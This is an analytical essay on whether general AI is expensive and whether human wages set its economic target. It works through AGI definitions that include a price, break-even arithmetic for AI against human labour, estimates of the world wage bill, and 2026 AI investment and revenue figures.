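# Is general AI expensive, and do human wages set its economic target?

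## The quantities being compared

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people are paid to do. Employers worldwide spend tens of trillions of dollars a year on labour. Some people treat that sum as the reward for building general AI, and one worker's wage as the price it has to undercut. Others doubt that anyone can build and run such a system at that price soon, or that wages would stay at their current level if someone did.

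An AI model has two main costs, training and inference. Training is the one-off process that produces the model, in which computers adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the model does well on its training material. Inference means running the finished model to do a piece of work, and each run costs money. Companies that sell access to language models measure text in tokens, each typically a word or part of a word, and charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model returns. *Efficient Agents* (2025) notes that output usually costs a good deal more than input. At made-up but plausible prices of $2 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a job that takes two million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens costs $10 per attempt.

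Computers process tokens by doing arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs per second. The two are easy to confuse. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Developers give the size of a training run in FLOP because the run ends and so has a total. Brains run continuously, so researchers who compare them with computers mostly use FLOP/s.

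### Four different sums of money

Four sums come up in this dispute, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with AI needs to know the worker's hourly wage. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and several competitors on realistic assignments from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes for each of the 220 publicly released tasks, which costs $361 at median wages, or about $54 an hour.

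The wage bill for an occupation, a country or the world is the total that employers pay for labour in a year, and it indicates how large the market could be. Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, and the wage bill of the whole world is on the order of $60 trillion. These totals don't help a firm decide whether to replace one accountant. They also aren't forecasts of anybody's revenue, because they reflect today's wages. A company that sold the same hours of work at a tenth of the wage would take in a tenth of the bill.

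Investors compare the cost of building general AI, meaning the training cost plus the cost of the research and failed runs that led up to it, with all the profit the system might later earn. How much building adds to the price of a human-equivalent hour depends almost entirely on how many hours customers buy. A human-equivalent hour is as much work as a competent person does in an hour, however long the machine takes. If a system costs $10 billion to build, that adds $1 to the price of each hour if customers buy 10 billion hours, and $100 if they buy only 100 million.

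The cost of building a model is already spent once it exists, so the decision to deploy it depends on the cost of running it, which includes more than the charge for tokens. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) counts software, hardware, deployment, monitoring, maintenance and integration in the cost of replacing one unit of labour, and treats that cost separately from the share of tasks the technology could perform.

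One of the four quantities can be high while another is low. A laboratory might build general AI for a tiny fraction of one year's wage bill but find that it costs $500 an hour to run, in which case most employers would keep their staff. Or the system might cost pennies to run, but so many competitors might sell the same thing that nobody recovers the cost of building it. "General AI is expensive" could describe either case.

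### Definitions of AGI with a price in them

Some definitions of AGI include a price. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran an essay contest in 2023 on the probability of AGI by 2043. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) described AGI as something like AI that developers can train quickly and affordably to perform "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". This definition includes two of the four sums, the cost of building and the cost of running. It is also broader than general AI as defined above, because nearly all valuable tasks would include physical work.

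In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed systems that would be too expensive to count as transformative AGI. These included an AI as intelligent as a person, able to advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, that needs outsized computing resources to train and run, and a robot that can do most human labour but costs too much to replace low-wage workers. They set "human cost" at $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of the training cost.

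Their reason for reading the definition this way explains well why a definition should include a price. They divided the dangers of AGI into single extraordinary feats, such as designing a catastrophic weapon, and the bulk performance of ordinary work. Cost hardly matters for a feat that only has to be done once, but it determines whether AI does ordinary work in bulk, which is what they took the contest to be about. The organisers, however, said that AGI was hard to define, that their real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI, and that they welcomed essays on related concepts. A brilliant but costly system would therefore not meet the contest's definition, though it could still matter a great deal to the organisers.

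Researchers who survey AI experts have used a price condition for longer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave the same definition and told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." The relevant price is therefore the one at which machines could do the work, whether or not any firm has bought them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept the definition, and the forecasts it collected gave even odds of reaching that point by 2047.

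The cost limit also varies between definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel whose definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows an inference cost of up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. If a worker is paid $60 an hour, a system that does the same work for $200 an hour would meet the panel's limit but not the contest's. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* sets its limit in computing power instead of dollars. It defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that lets an AI company run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer, on 5% of its compute budget. The relevant price for such a company is the opportunity cost of the chips, meaning what they would have earned in their best other use.

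Other definitions don't include a price. OpenAI's charter defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a system could meet this definition at ruinous expense. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) lists tests of the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person and describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

The $100 billion figure from a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft often appears in the same lists. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) repeats it as a requirement that OpenAI's systems be able to generate that much in profits, while The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as returns for early investors. Both versions test earnings, which are a poor guide to generality or cost per hour, because a narrow product with an enormous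 market could pass and general AI sold at thin margins might not.

These differences can change whether the same machine counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and finds that only a definition based on task performance supports it. The economic definitions leave the question undecided because they require evidence that AI is replacing labour, which test scores do not provide.

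### The break-even point

For a single task the comparison comes down to one inequality. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, start from the fact that a language model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so a correct answer costs the price of one attempt divided by *p*. They compare this with the cost of hiring an expert. Their formula leaves out the person who has to find out whether the attempt worked. With *c* for the cost of an attempt, *v* for the cost of checking it, *w* for the hourly wage and *h* for the hours the task takes by hand, AI is cheaper when

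$$\frac{c+v}{p} < w \times h$$

Suppose a worker paid $60 an hour takes two hours to do a task, so it costs $120 by hand. An AI attempt costs $10, and checking it takes 45 minutes of the same worker's time, which costs $45. If half the attempts succeed, an acceptable result costs $55/0.5 = $110, slightly less than doing the task by hand. If a quarter succeed, it costs $220, and $180 of that is checking, so AI would cost more than the worker even if the model were free. The break-even success rate is 55/120, about 46%.

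Few people would keep retrying until something works. Most would try once or twice and then do the job themselves. In the example, one attempt followed by hand work where needed costs $55 + 0.5 × $120 = $115 at the higher success rate and $145 at the lower one. The gains and losses are smaller than with unlimited retries, but the AI still saves money at the higher rate and loses money at the lower one. In general, *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*wh* is less than *wh* exactly when (*c* + *v*)/*p* is, so under the formula's assumptions the number of retries changes how much an employer gains or loses but not whether using the AI saves money.

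Patwardhan and colleagues did this calculation for four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. They put the average review at 109 minutes and $86, and counted an attempt as a success when an expert grader preferred the model's work to a professional's. Each ratio below is the cost of working by hand divided by the cost of using AI, so a ratio under 1 means AI costs more.

| Model | Success rate | Model's bill only | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
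|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o costs about seven cents per attempt in model fees, against 76 cents for GPT-5. But GPT-4o needs eight attempts per success on average, each with an $86 review, so a success costs nearly $690 in total for work that a professional does for $361. GPT-5 costs about a third as much per success as GPT-4o. At these prices, the model fee *c* hardly affects the total, which depends mainly on the success rate *p* and on the size of the review cost *v* relative to the wage cost. Even a model that succeeded every time would cost about a quarter as much as the professional, because someone would still have to review everything it produced.

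Checking is sometimes a smaller part of the cost. In *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models, a reviewer paid $50 an hour spends 20 seconds on each image, which costs about 28 cents. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) assumes that checking an answer costs ten cents and that a person would charge a dollar to write it. If the model itself costs almost nothing, a success rate a little above 10% is then enough to break even. The corresponding break-even rate on the GDPval tasks is 24%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats automation and verification as separate conditions, and a task can meet either one without the other. Firms automate a task only when the agent costs less than the wage, and they can verify the result only if verification costs less than they are willing to pay for it.

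The inequality rests on two assumptions that often fail. One is that attempts are independent. Suppose the success rate in the worked example is 50% because the model always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half. One attempt followed by hand work still costs $115 on average, but a second attempt at the failures is wasted and raises the average to $142.50, well above the cost of doing everything by hand. Dependence can also help. Patwardhan and colleagues think their analysis penalises the models too heavily, since a professional who sees what went wrong can improve the instructions before trying again.

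The other assumption is that checking is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a simple correction for missed errors, which divides the time AI saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. The result is the time per error at which the saving disappears. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if a missed error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. In the worked example, where AI saves $10, the same error rate would wipe out the saving once each error cost more than about $333. Patwardhan and colleagues leave such costs out of their table, and their graders marked roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic if used in real life. They also leave out the cost of reviewing the professional's work and of the times when it is no good, which makes the human side look cheaper.

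An employer can always shrink *v* by checking less, which makes the AI look cheaper. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, not people, that had to check nine figures in each draft. When told that the drafting model made only a tenth of its actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the drafts, up from none. Skipping the check makes sense only when errors are very rare. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but missing it wastes 600 minutes. In Lijo's model, checking then takes more time than it saves only if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident of that, an employer would first have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

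## How large the world's wage bill is

The usual way to estimate the world's wage bill is to multiply the value of everything the world produces in a year by the share that goes to labour. For 2025 this gives about $62 trillion. Estimates of world output agree closely, but labour's share depends on how the estimate treats self-employed people.

### World output times the labour share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), puts the world's total for 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) has almost the same figure, $118.4 trillion. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates labour's share of GDP, which the UN Statistics Division's *Reduced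 inequalities* gives as 52.6% for 2025. Multiplying the two:

$$118.2 \times 0.526 \approx 62.2 \text{ trillion dollars}$$

The other $56 trillion of GDP includes taxes on products and depreciation as well as profit. Depreciation is the wear on machines and buildings, which owners have to pay to repair or replace before they earn a profit.

Labour's share moves slowly. It was 53.0% in 2015 and fell by 0.4 percentage points over the following decade, or roughly $470 billion a year at today's output. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports the ILO's finding that productivity rose by 58% and labour income by 53% over the two decades to 2024. That implies labour's share fell by about 3%, or less than two percentage points.

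The wage bill therefore grows mostly because output grows. In April 2026 the IMF projected world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 and $158.4 trillion for 2031. If labour's share stayed the same, the wage bill would be $66 trillion in 2026 and $83 trillion in 2031. *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (Voronoi, 2026) reports that the IMF's October forecast raised the 2026 output figure to more than $128 trillion, which would make the wage bill about $67 trillion. There is a separate dispute over whether labour's share would hold if AI took over much of the work.

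### People who work for themselves

The ILO's *Indicator 10.4.1* (2024) counts the labour income of the self-employed as well as the compensation of employees. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that this includes only the part of self-employed people's income that rewards work. A shopkeeper who owns her shop, for example, doesn't draw a wage. Her takings pay her partly for her hours and partly for the money she has put into the premises and stock, and her accounts don't separate the two. According to the World Bank's *Indicator*, national figures would not be comparable without the labour income of the self-employed, because they make up a large share of the world's workforce, and a larger share in poorer countries.

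The shopkeeper's income can be split in more than one way. In its technical note *Update for female labor share* (2025), the World Inequality Lab, a research centre, treats a flat 70% of self-employment income as pay for work. If the self-employed earn 30% of a country's GDP, this rule adds 21 percentage points to the country's labour share. Counting employees alone would add nothing, and counting all self-employment income would add 30 points. For a country of small farmers and traders, this choice matters far more than errors in measuring GDP.

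Labour-share figures with the same name may not be comparable. Statistics Denmark's *Target 10.4* (2026) reports a labour share of 50.7% for 2025 under the same UN indicator as the ILO, but divides only the compensation of employees by GDP. Denmark's share would be higher on the ILO's definition.

The $62 trillion may be slightly low for a related reason. The UN Statistics Division expresses the fall in labour's share in purchasing-power dollars, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the world average weights countries by purchasing power. Poor countries count for more under that weighting than at market exchange rates, and some of them have low labour shares. DBnomics' *SDG indicator 10.4.1* (2023), which reproduces an older edition of the ILO's data, lists labour shares of about 45% for Afghanistan and Angola in 2020, including the self-employed. The shares in Denmark and the United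 States are higher than that even when only employees are counted. If weighting by market rates raised the world share, each extra percentage point would add $1.2 trillion to the total.

### Mechanize's figures

In April 2025, Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, presented workers' total pay as the size of its market. On its website, quoted by Dyos (2025) in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, the company put annual pay at around $18 trillion in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide.

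The world figure holds up. Output in 2024 was $111.6 trillion, and 52.6% of that is $59 trillion.

The American figure of $18 trillion looks high. *National income* (2025), the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' accounts available when Mechanize launched, puts employee compensation in 2024 at $15.0 trillion. The self-employed would have to add $3 trillion of labour income to bring the total to $18 trillion. Under the World Inequality Lab's 70% rule, their total income would then have to be about $4.3 trillion, more than a quarter of what all employees received. That seems too much for a country where most people work for an employer. Another year's growth doesn't close the gap either, since the Bureau's *Gross Domestic Income* (2026) puts compensation in 2025 at $15.8 trillion.

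World Report Now's *GDP by country* lists American GDP as $30.8 trillion in 2025, and employees' compensation is 51% of that. The United States therefore accounts for about a quarter of the world's wage bill, even without counting its self-employed.

### What changes the total

The compensation figures include what employers pay on top of wages, such as contributions to pensions and social insurance. In the United States these supplements came to $2.8 trillion in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* (2026). Wages and salaries made up the remaining $13 trillion or so, so American employers paid an average of 21 cents on top of each dollar of wages. An employer who replaces a worker with AI stops paying both, so the comparison should include both. At that rate, the supplements would raise the hourly cost of the professionals in GDPval from $54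 to about $65.

Removing contributions from the world total at the American rate leaves about $51 trillion. This probably takes off too much in poorer countries. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* reports that 57.8% of the world's workforce was in informal employment in 2024, without adequate social security or legal protection. Their employers are unlikely to pay much for them beyond wages.

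The method of converting currencies makes a much larger difference. Market exchange rates give the number of dollars a sum would buy at a bank. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for the fact that a haircut or a month's rent costs fewer dollars in a poor country than in a rich one. StatisticsTimes' *Projected world GDP ranking*, which uses IMF figures, puts China's 2025 output at $19.5 trillion at market rates and about $41 trillion at PPP. World output rises to $210.3 trillion at PPP, and the wage bill to $111 trillion.

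The total at market exchange rates is the right one to compare with the price of AI, although the PPP total is a better guide to what workers can buy with their pay. A company in Lagos that buys tokens from an American laboratory pays in dollars, and its alternative is to pay a local salary, which it could convert into dollars at the market rate. The salary buys more in Lagos than the same dollars would in America, which helps the worker but doesn't make her more expensive to employ.

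None of these totals includes unpaid work at home, such as cooking, cleaning and looking after children or elderly parents, much of which is done by women. *Women's share of labour income 'barely shifts' in 35 years* (Global Government Forum, 2025) reports the World Inequality Report's finding that women receive 28.2% of the world's labour income and still work more than men.

Unpaid work could add roughly $20 trillion to the total. The UN's figures of 3.6 billion workers and an employment rate of 57.9% imply about 6.2 billion people of working age. The $20 trillion assumes that each does two hours of unpaid work a day, and values that work at half the average cost of a paid hour, which is about $8.60, as worked out below. At the full rate, the addition would be $39 trillion. The right price is debatable, since one could use what a cleaner or nanny would charge, or what the person could have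 earned in that time.

| What the total covers, 2025 | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Wages only, market exchange rates (contributions removed at the US rate) | 51 |
| Wages and employers' contributions, market exchange rates | 62 |
| The same with two unpaid hours a day per working-age person | 82–101 |
| Wages and employers' contributions, PPP | 111 |

Of these figures, $62 trillion is the most useful for estimating what AI might replace in employers' budgets. Automating unpaid work at home would save employers no money, though the people who do that work might welcome it.

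### The part that is cognitive work

General AI as defined here does cognitive work, but the $62 trillion also includes wages for bricklaying, nursing and harvesting. Mechanize's market figure is just as broad, although its founder said the company would start with white-collar work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'* (2025).

National accounts record who received income, but they don't separate pay for mental work from pay for physical work. As a rough check, workers in the 44 occupations GDPval covers earn $3 trillion, which is 23% of American wages and salaries. This is more of a floor than an estimate for the United States, because many people in other occupations also work at computers.

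For the world, the answer depends on two numbers: the fraction of workers who do cognitive jobs, *n*, and how many times as much they earn as everyone else, *r*. Their share of the wage bill is then

$$\frac{nr}{nr + (1-n)}$$

If 15% of workers have cognitive jobs and earn twice as much as the rest, they receive 26% of all labour income, or $16 trillion. If 25% have them and earn three times as much, they receive half, or $31 trillion. Both pairs of values are guesses, so the range shows how sensitive the answer is to them and is not a measurement. The pay ratio matters about as much as the headcount. If 25% of workers have cognitive jobs but earn only twice as much, their share drops from 50% to 40%, or by about $6 trillion.

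Market exchange rates raise the cognitive share of the wage bill because they give most weight to rich countries, where more people work at desks. A PPP total would give more weight to countries with many farmers and labourers, so its cognitive share would probably be smaller.

The range also assumes that every job is wholly cognitive or wholly physical, but few are. Nurses write up notes and builders order materials. If such tasks take up a tenth of the paid time in physical jobs, they add another $3 trillion to $5 trillion of cognitive work. Employers can't easily turn this into savings. A hospital that automates nurses' notes saves on wages only if it can then run a ward with fewer nurses. Many office jobs also include meetings, site visits or a signature that the law requires from a person, so counting these jobs as wholly cognitive overstates what software alone could do.

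### The cost of an average hour

Dividing $62.2 trillion among 3.6 billion workers gives about $17,300 each a year. If each works 2,000 hours a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), the average hour costs about $8.60. At 1,800 hours a year it would cost $9.60, and at 2,200 it would cost $7.85. Cognitive work costs more, averaging $15 or $17 an hour under the two sets of guesses above.

Hardly anyone is near the world average. India and the United Kingdom each produced about $4.0 trillion in 2025, but India has roughly twenty times as many people. For 2026, StatisticsTimes lists GDP per head of $59,750 in Finland, $15,223 for the world and $1,378 in Nigeria. If labour costs varied between countries in proportion to GDP per head, an average hour would cost about $34 in Finland and 78 cents in Nigeria. This conversion is crude because it assumes that labour's share of GDP, the employment rate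 and the length of the working year are the same everywhere, but the gap is more than forty to one, so it would still be wide even with a good deal of error.

In 2025, 284 million workers lived in extreme poverty, according to the ILO findings in CrackitToday's *Employment and Social Trends 2026 Report*. Their households lived on less per person than the international poverty line.

The table compares two possible prices for a human-equivalent hour of AI work, including checking and failed attempts, with these rough labour costs.

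| Whose hour | Labour cost | AI at $5 an hour | AI at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker, Nigeria | $0.78 | costs more | costs more |
| Average worker, world | $8.60 | costs less | costs more |
| Average worker, Finland | $34 | costs less | costs less |
| Professionals in GDPval, with contributions | $65 | costs less | costs less |

The $25 column uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for "human cost", which is a rich country's price for labor. If every worker in the world cost $25 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, the wage bill would be $180 trillion, about one and a half times world GDP. A system at $25 an hour would still cost less than most office work in rich countries, where much of the money is, but nearly three times as much as the average worker worldwide.

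The table's assumption that AI has the same price everywhere isn't quite right, because part of that price is the wage of the person who reviews the work. Suppose the professional and the reviewer in GDPval both earned a fortieth as much, about $1.34 an hour, while GPT-5's fee and success rate stayed the same. Doing the task by hand would cost $9.03 and a review would cost $2.15. Repeated attempts with GPT-5 would produce an acceptable result for about $7.50, so AI would still be slightly cheaper.

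The wage above which AI saves money depends on the agent's fee. If the fee rose from 76 cents to $10 an attempt and the success rate stayed at 39%, AI would save money only where the professional earns more than about $9.80 an hour. At a fee of $50, the threshold would be about $49, which is more than most of the world's workers earn and close to the $54 that the professionals in GDPval cost. Low wages therefore protect workers much better against an expensive agent than against a cheap one whose main cost is human review.

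These sums measure what employers now spend on labour, which can be very different from what the work is worth to its buyers. Suppose a manufacturer pays a translator $200 to put a contract into Polish, and the contract earns the manufacturer $20,000. Only the $200 enters the wage bill. If software did the translation for $2, spending on it would fall by 99%, but the contract would be worth just as much. The wage bill also leaves out unmet demand, such as that of a small exporter who would pay up to $50 for a translation and so buys none at $200.

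## The case that wages are the market general AI will compete for

Mechanize, a company launched by Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of the AI research group Epoch AI, treats the wage bill as a market because employers already pay it. An AI that could do an accountant's work would compete for money that firms already set aside for accountants, whereas sellers of most new products have to persuade customers to buy something they have never bought before.

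The argument also depends on the AI being general. Payroll software competes with other payroll software, and a company that also wants to sell to hospitals has to write a different program. A general substitute for labour could compete in every occupation, so its developer could spread the development cost over far more hours of work than was possible for any earlier product. Even a small share of a market worth $60 trillion a year would repay an enormous investment. Dyos reports that Mechanize called the market "absurdly large" on its website.

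Mechanize is taking a step towards this market by building simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI agents. According to PYMNTS, the simulations are meant to cover using a computer, finishing long tasks that have no clear measure of success, coordinating with others and changing priorities after an interruption. The obvious customers are AI developers, who would have to earn money now spent on wages before any of it reached Mechanize.

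### Other companies that measure the market this way

A company's total addressable market is the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer. Alex Brunicki, a co-founder of the investment firm Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, arguably replaces human coding work from start to finish. He said the market for such a product is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Earlier business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them, so its makers competed for software budgets.

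Anthropic came close to this view in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale. It put the economic value of knowledge workers' work in 2025 at more than $40 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, which calls the figure hard to verify independently. That would be too high as an estimate of pay, because it is almost two-thirds of the world's wage bill, and the rough estimates above put the share for cognitive jobs between a quarter and a half. But "economic value" may include the profit that employers make from the work. If labour received the usual 52.6% of the value, the pay would be about $21 trillion, within the earlier range.

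Anthropic's claim was also milder than Mechanize's. Anthropic described its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive and so increasing the value of their work. A company can earn money that way without taking over anyone's wages.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, estimated its addressable market at $28.5 trillion, as Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) first reported. In the breakdown published by Fortune (2026), which excludes China and Russia, AI makes up $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. SpaceX based its AI figure on projections of the AI market, not on payroll, but it is hard to see where else $22.7 trillion could come from. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to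 Asianet Newsable's *Forget SpaceX's TAM*.

### What a buyer would pay for an hour

The payroll argument also depends on a price for each hour of work. In the early 2020s, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new, one could set very wide bounds on what a buyer would pay for the first AI as smart as the smartest person.

The lower bound was what employers already paid very able people. A senior software engineer at Google earned about $250,000 a year, or $125 an hour. The upper bound was what a country could afford if it thought its survival depended on such a system. The Manhattan Project cost about 1% of American GDP. In the early 2020s, 1% of GDP was about $227 billion, and spending that much every year on one system running day and night comes to about $26 million an hour. This upper bound is generous because the government spread the Manhattan Project's cost over several years.

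The upper bound is about 200,000 times the lower one because the buyer has different alternatives in each case. A firm can hire a different engineer if one charges too much, so competition keeps the hourly price well below what the best engineer might be worth to a desperate buyer. A government that wants the only superhuman scientist in the world has nobody else to hire. The bounds also apply to different quantities. $227 billion buys a year of one system at $26 million an hour, or a year of work from about 900,000 engineers at $125 an hour. A country might pay the high price for the first system, but it wouldn't pay that for the millionth copy.

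Since GPT-3, several companies have begun selling anyone access to their models by the token, long before those models could do all cognitive work. In GPT-3's day, it was natural to imagine the first general AI as a single giant machine that only a government could afford to run. The companies' prices are far below both bounds. On the GDPval assignments, GPT-5's fee comes to about $1.95 per success, or 29 cents per hour of professional work, though human review adds much more to the cost. The $125 was a lower bound on what the work is worth to a buyer, and competing sellers can charge much less than that.

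Private companies are now spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Four large technology companies and SpaceX plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, or 2.7% of American GDP in 2025. They expect to earn it back from millions of customers, so the hourly price that matters to them is much closer to a wage than to $26 million.

### How much profit the investment needs

Suppose investors spend $1 trillion on data centres, want a return of 10% a year, and expect the equipment to be worthless after five years. They need the same yearly payment as a lender would on a five-year loan at 10%:

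$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times \frac{0.10}{1 - 1.10^{-5}} \approx \$264\text{ billion}$$

The $264 billion is 0.44% of the $60 trillion wage bill, which is why such large investments look reasonable when compared with wages. It has to be operating profit before depreciation, because the payments already include repayment of the original $1 trillion.

The yearly payment depends on how long the equipment lasts. It would be $402 billion if chips became obsolete after three years, but $117 billion for buildings and power connections that lasted 20 years. If investors thought the project had a one in four chance of success and that they would lose everything if it failed, they would need about $1.06 trillion a year if it succeeded, or 1.8% of the wage bill.

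Even so, 0.44% is the share of the wage bill that has to become profit. The share of the world's work that AI has to do is larger, for two reasons. Some of the revenue goes on running costs, and AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces. If the profit margin is *m* and the AI company receives a fraction *d* of the wages it replaces, the share of the wage bill it has to replace is

$$\frac{0.44\%}{m \times d}$$

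The table gives this share for each $1 trillion invested.

| AI company's price, as a share of the wages replaced | 40% margin | 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 1% | 110% | 220% |

If AI is priced close to wages, it has to take over only 1% or 2% of the world's paid work to bring in enough revenue. At a hundredth of wages, it would fall short even if it replaced every worker in the world.

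GPT-5's fee on GDPval is even lower than the one in the bottom row, which may look far-fetched. The developer receives $1.95 for a successful assignment that replaces $361 of professional time, or about 0.5% of the wage. If AI did all the world's work on those terms, developers would take in about $325 billion a year. At a 40% margin, their profit would be $130 billion, half the return required on $1 trillion of capital. Employers would spend most of the rest of the wage bill on reviewers. The developers' share could rise well above 0.5%, because agents that work for longer use more tokens and bring in more revenue per task.

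Falling prices also bring in new customers. If AI cost a tenth as much as people and buyers responded by ordering ten times as much work, spending would stay where it was. The last row of the table is therefore impossible only if demand stays fixed. But an investor who counts on demand growing is relying on revenue from work that nobody pays for today, rather than on the current wage bill.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

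Amazon accounts for the largest share of the $828 billion, at $220 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Alphabet may spend as much as $205 billion and Meta as much as $145 billion. Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion, and SpaceX at most $88 billion. Without SpaceX, the companies' own guidance totals $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

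On the terms above, spending of $828 billion requires about $218 billion a year in profit for five years. That figure overstates what AI has to earn, because the spending also covers ordinary cloud computing, Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets.

But the companies will invest again next year. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. If it stayed at that level, after five years the industry would be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once. It would need $1.32 trillion a year in profit, or 2.2% of the wage bill. At a 40% margin, that would require $3.3 trillion in annual revenue, more than the current combined revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500.

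Revenue at the two leading sellers of AI models is still far below such sums. A run rate projects a full year's revenue from a recent period. None of these figures has been through a full-year audit.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
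| Run rate | $81 billion at end of October (company's own figure) | About $50 billion at end of November (no source given) |

Anthropic's quarterly figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and its run rate from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's revenue figure comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), its loss from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and its run rate from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Bloomberg reports that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

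Together the run rates come to $131 billion, or 0.22% of $60 trillion. Even all of that would be less than the $218 billion, and only part of it reaches the owners of data centres. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, out of revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That is about 55% of revenue, and the owners have to pay for electricity and staff out of it before they make a profit. The owners also have other customers. Amazon's cloud business, much of which is unrelated to these two companies, had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter.

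The trend is the stronger evidence for the optimists. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so its October run rate was almost 18 times the previous year's revenue. But growth has been uneven. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. OpenAI's grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, but EconoTimes reports that its run rate then stayed flat for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

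Most of Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 comes from revaluing notes that can convert into shares, which became more expensive on paper as the company's value rose. The loss is therefore little evidence of whether selling AI is profitable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi counts the company as profitable because its cash flow in the first half was positive, at $3.9 billion. It had an operating loss of $693 million over the same months.

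Anthropic's spending commitments are large compared with its revenue. It has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026. If sales continued at October's pace, that $70.7 billion would equal 87% of the year's revenue.

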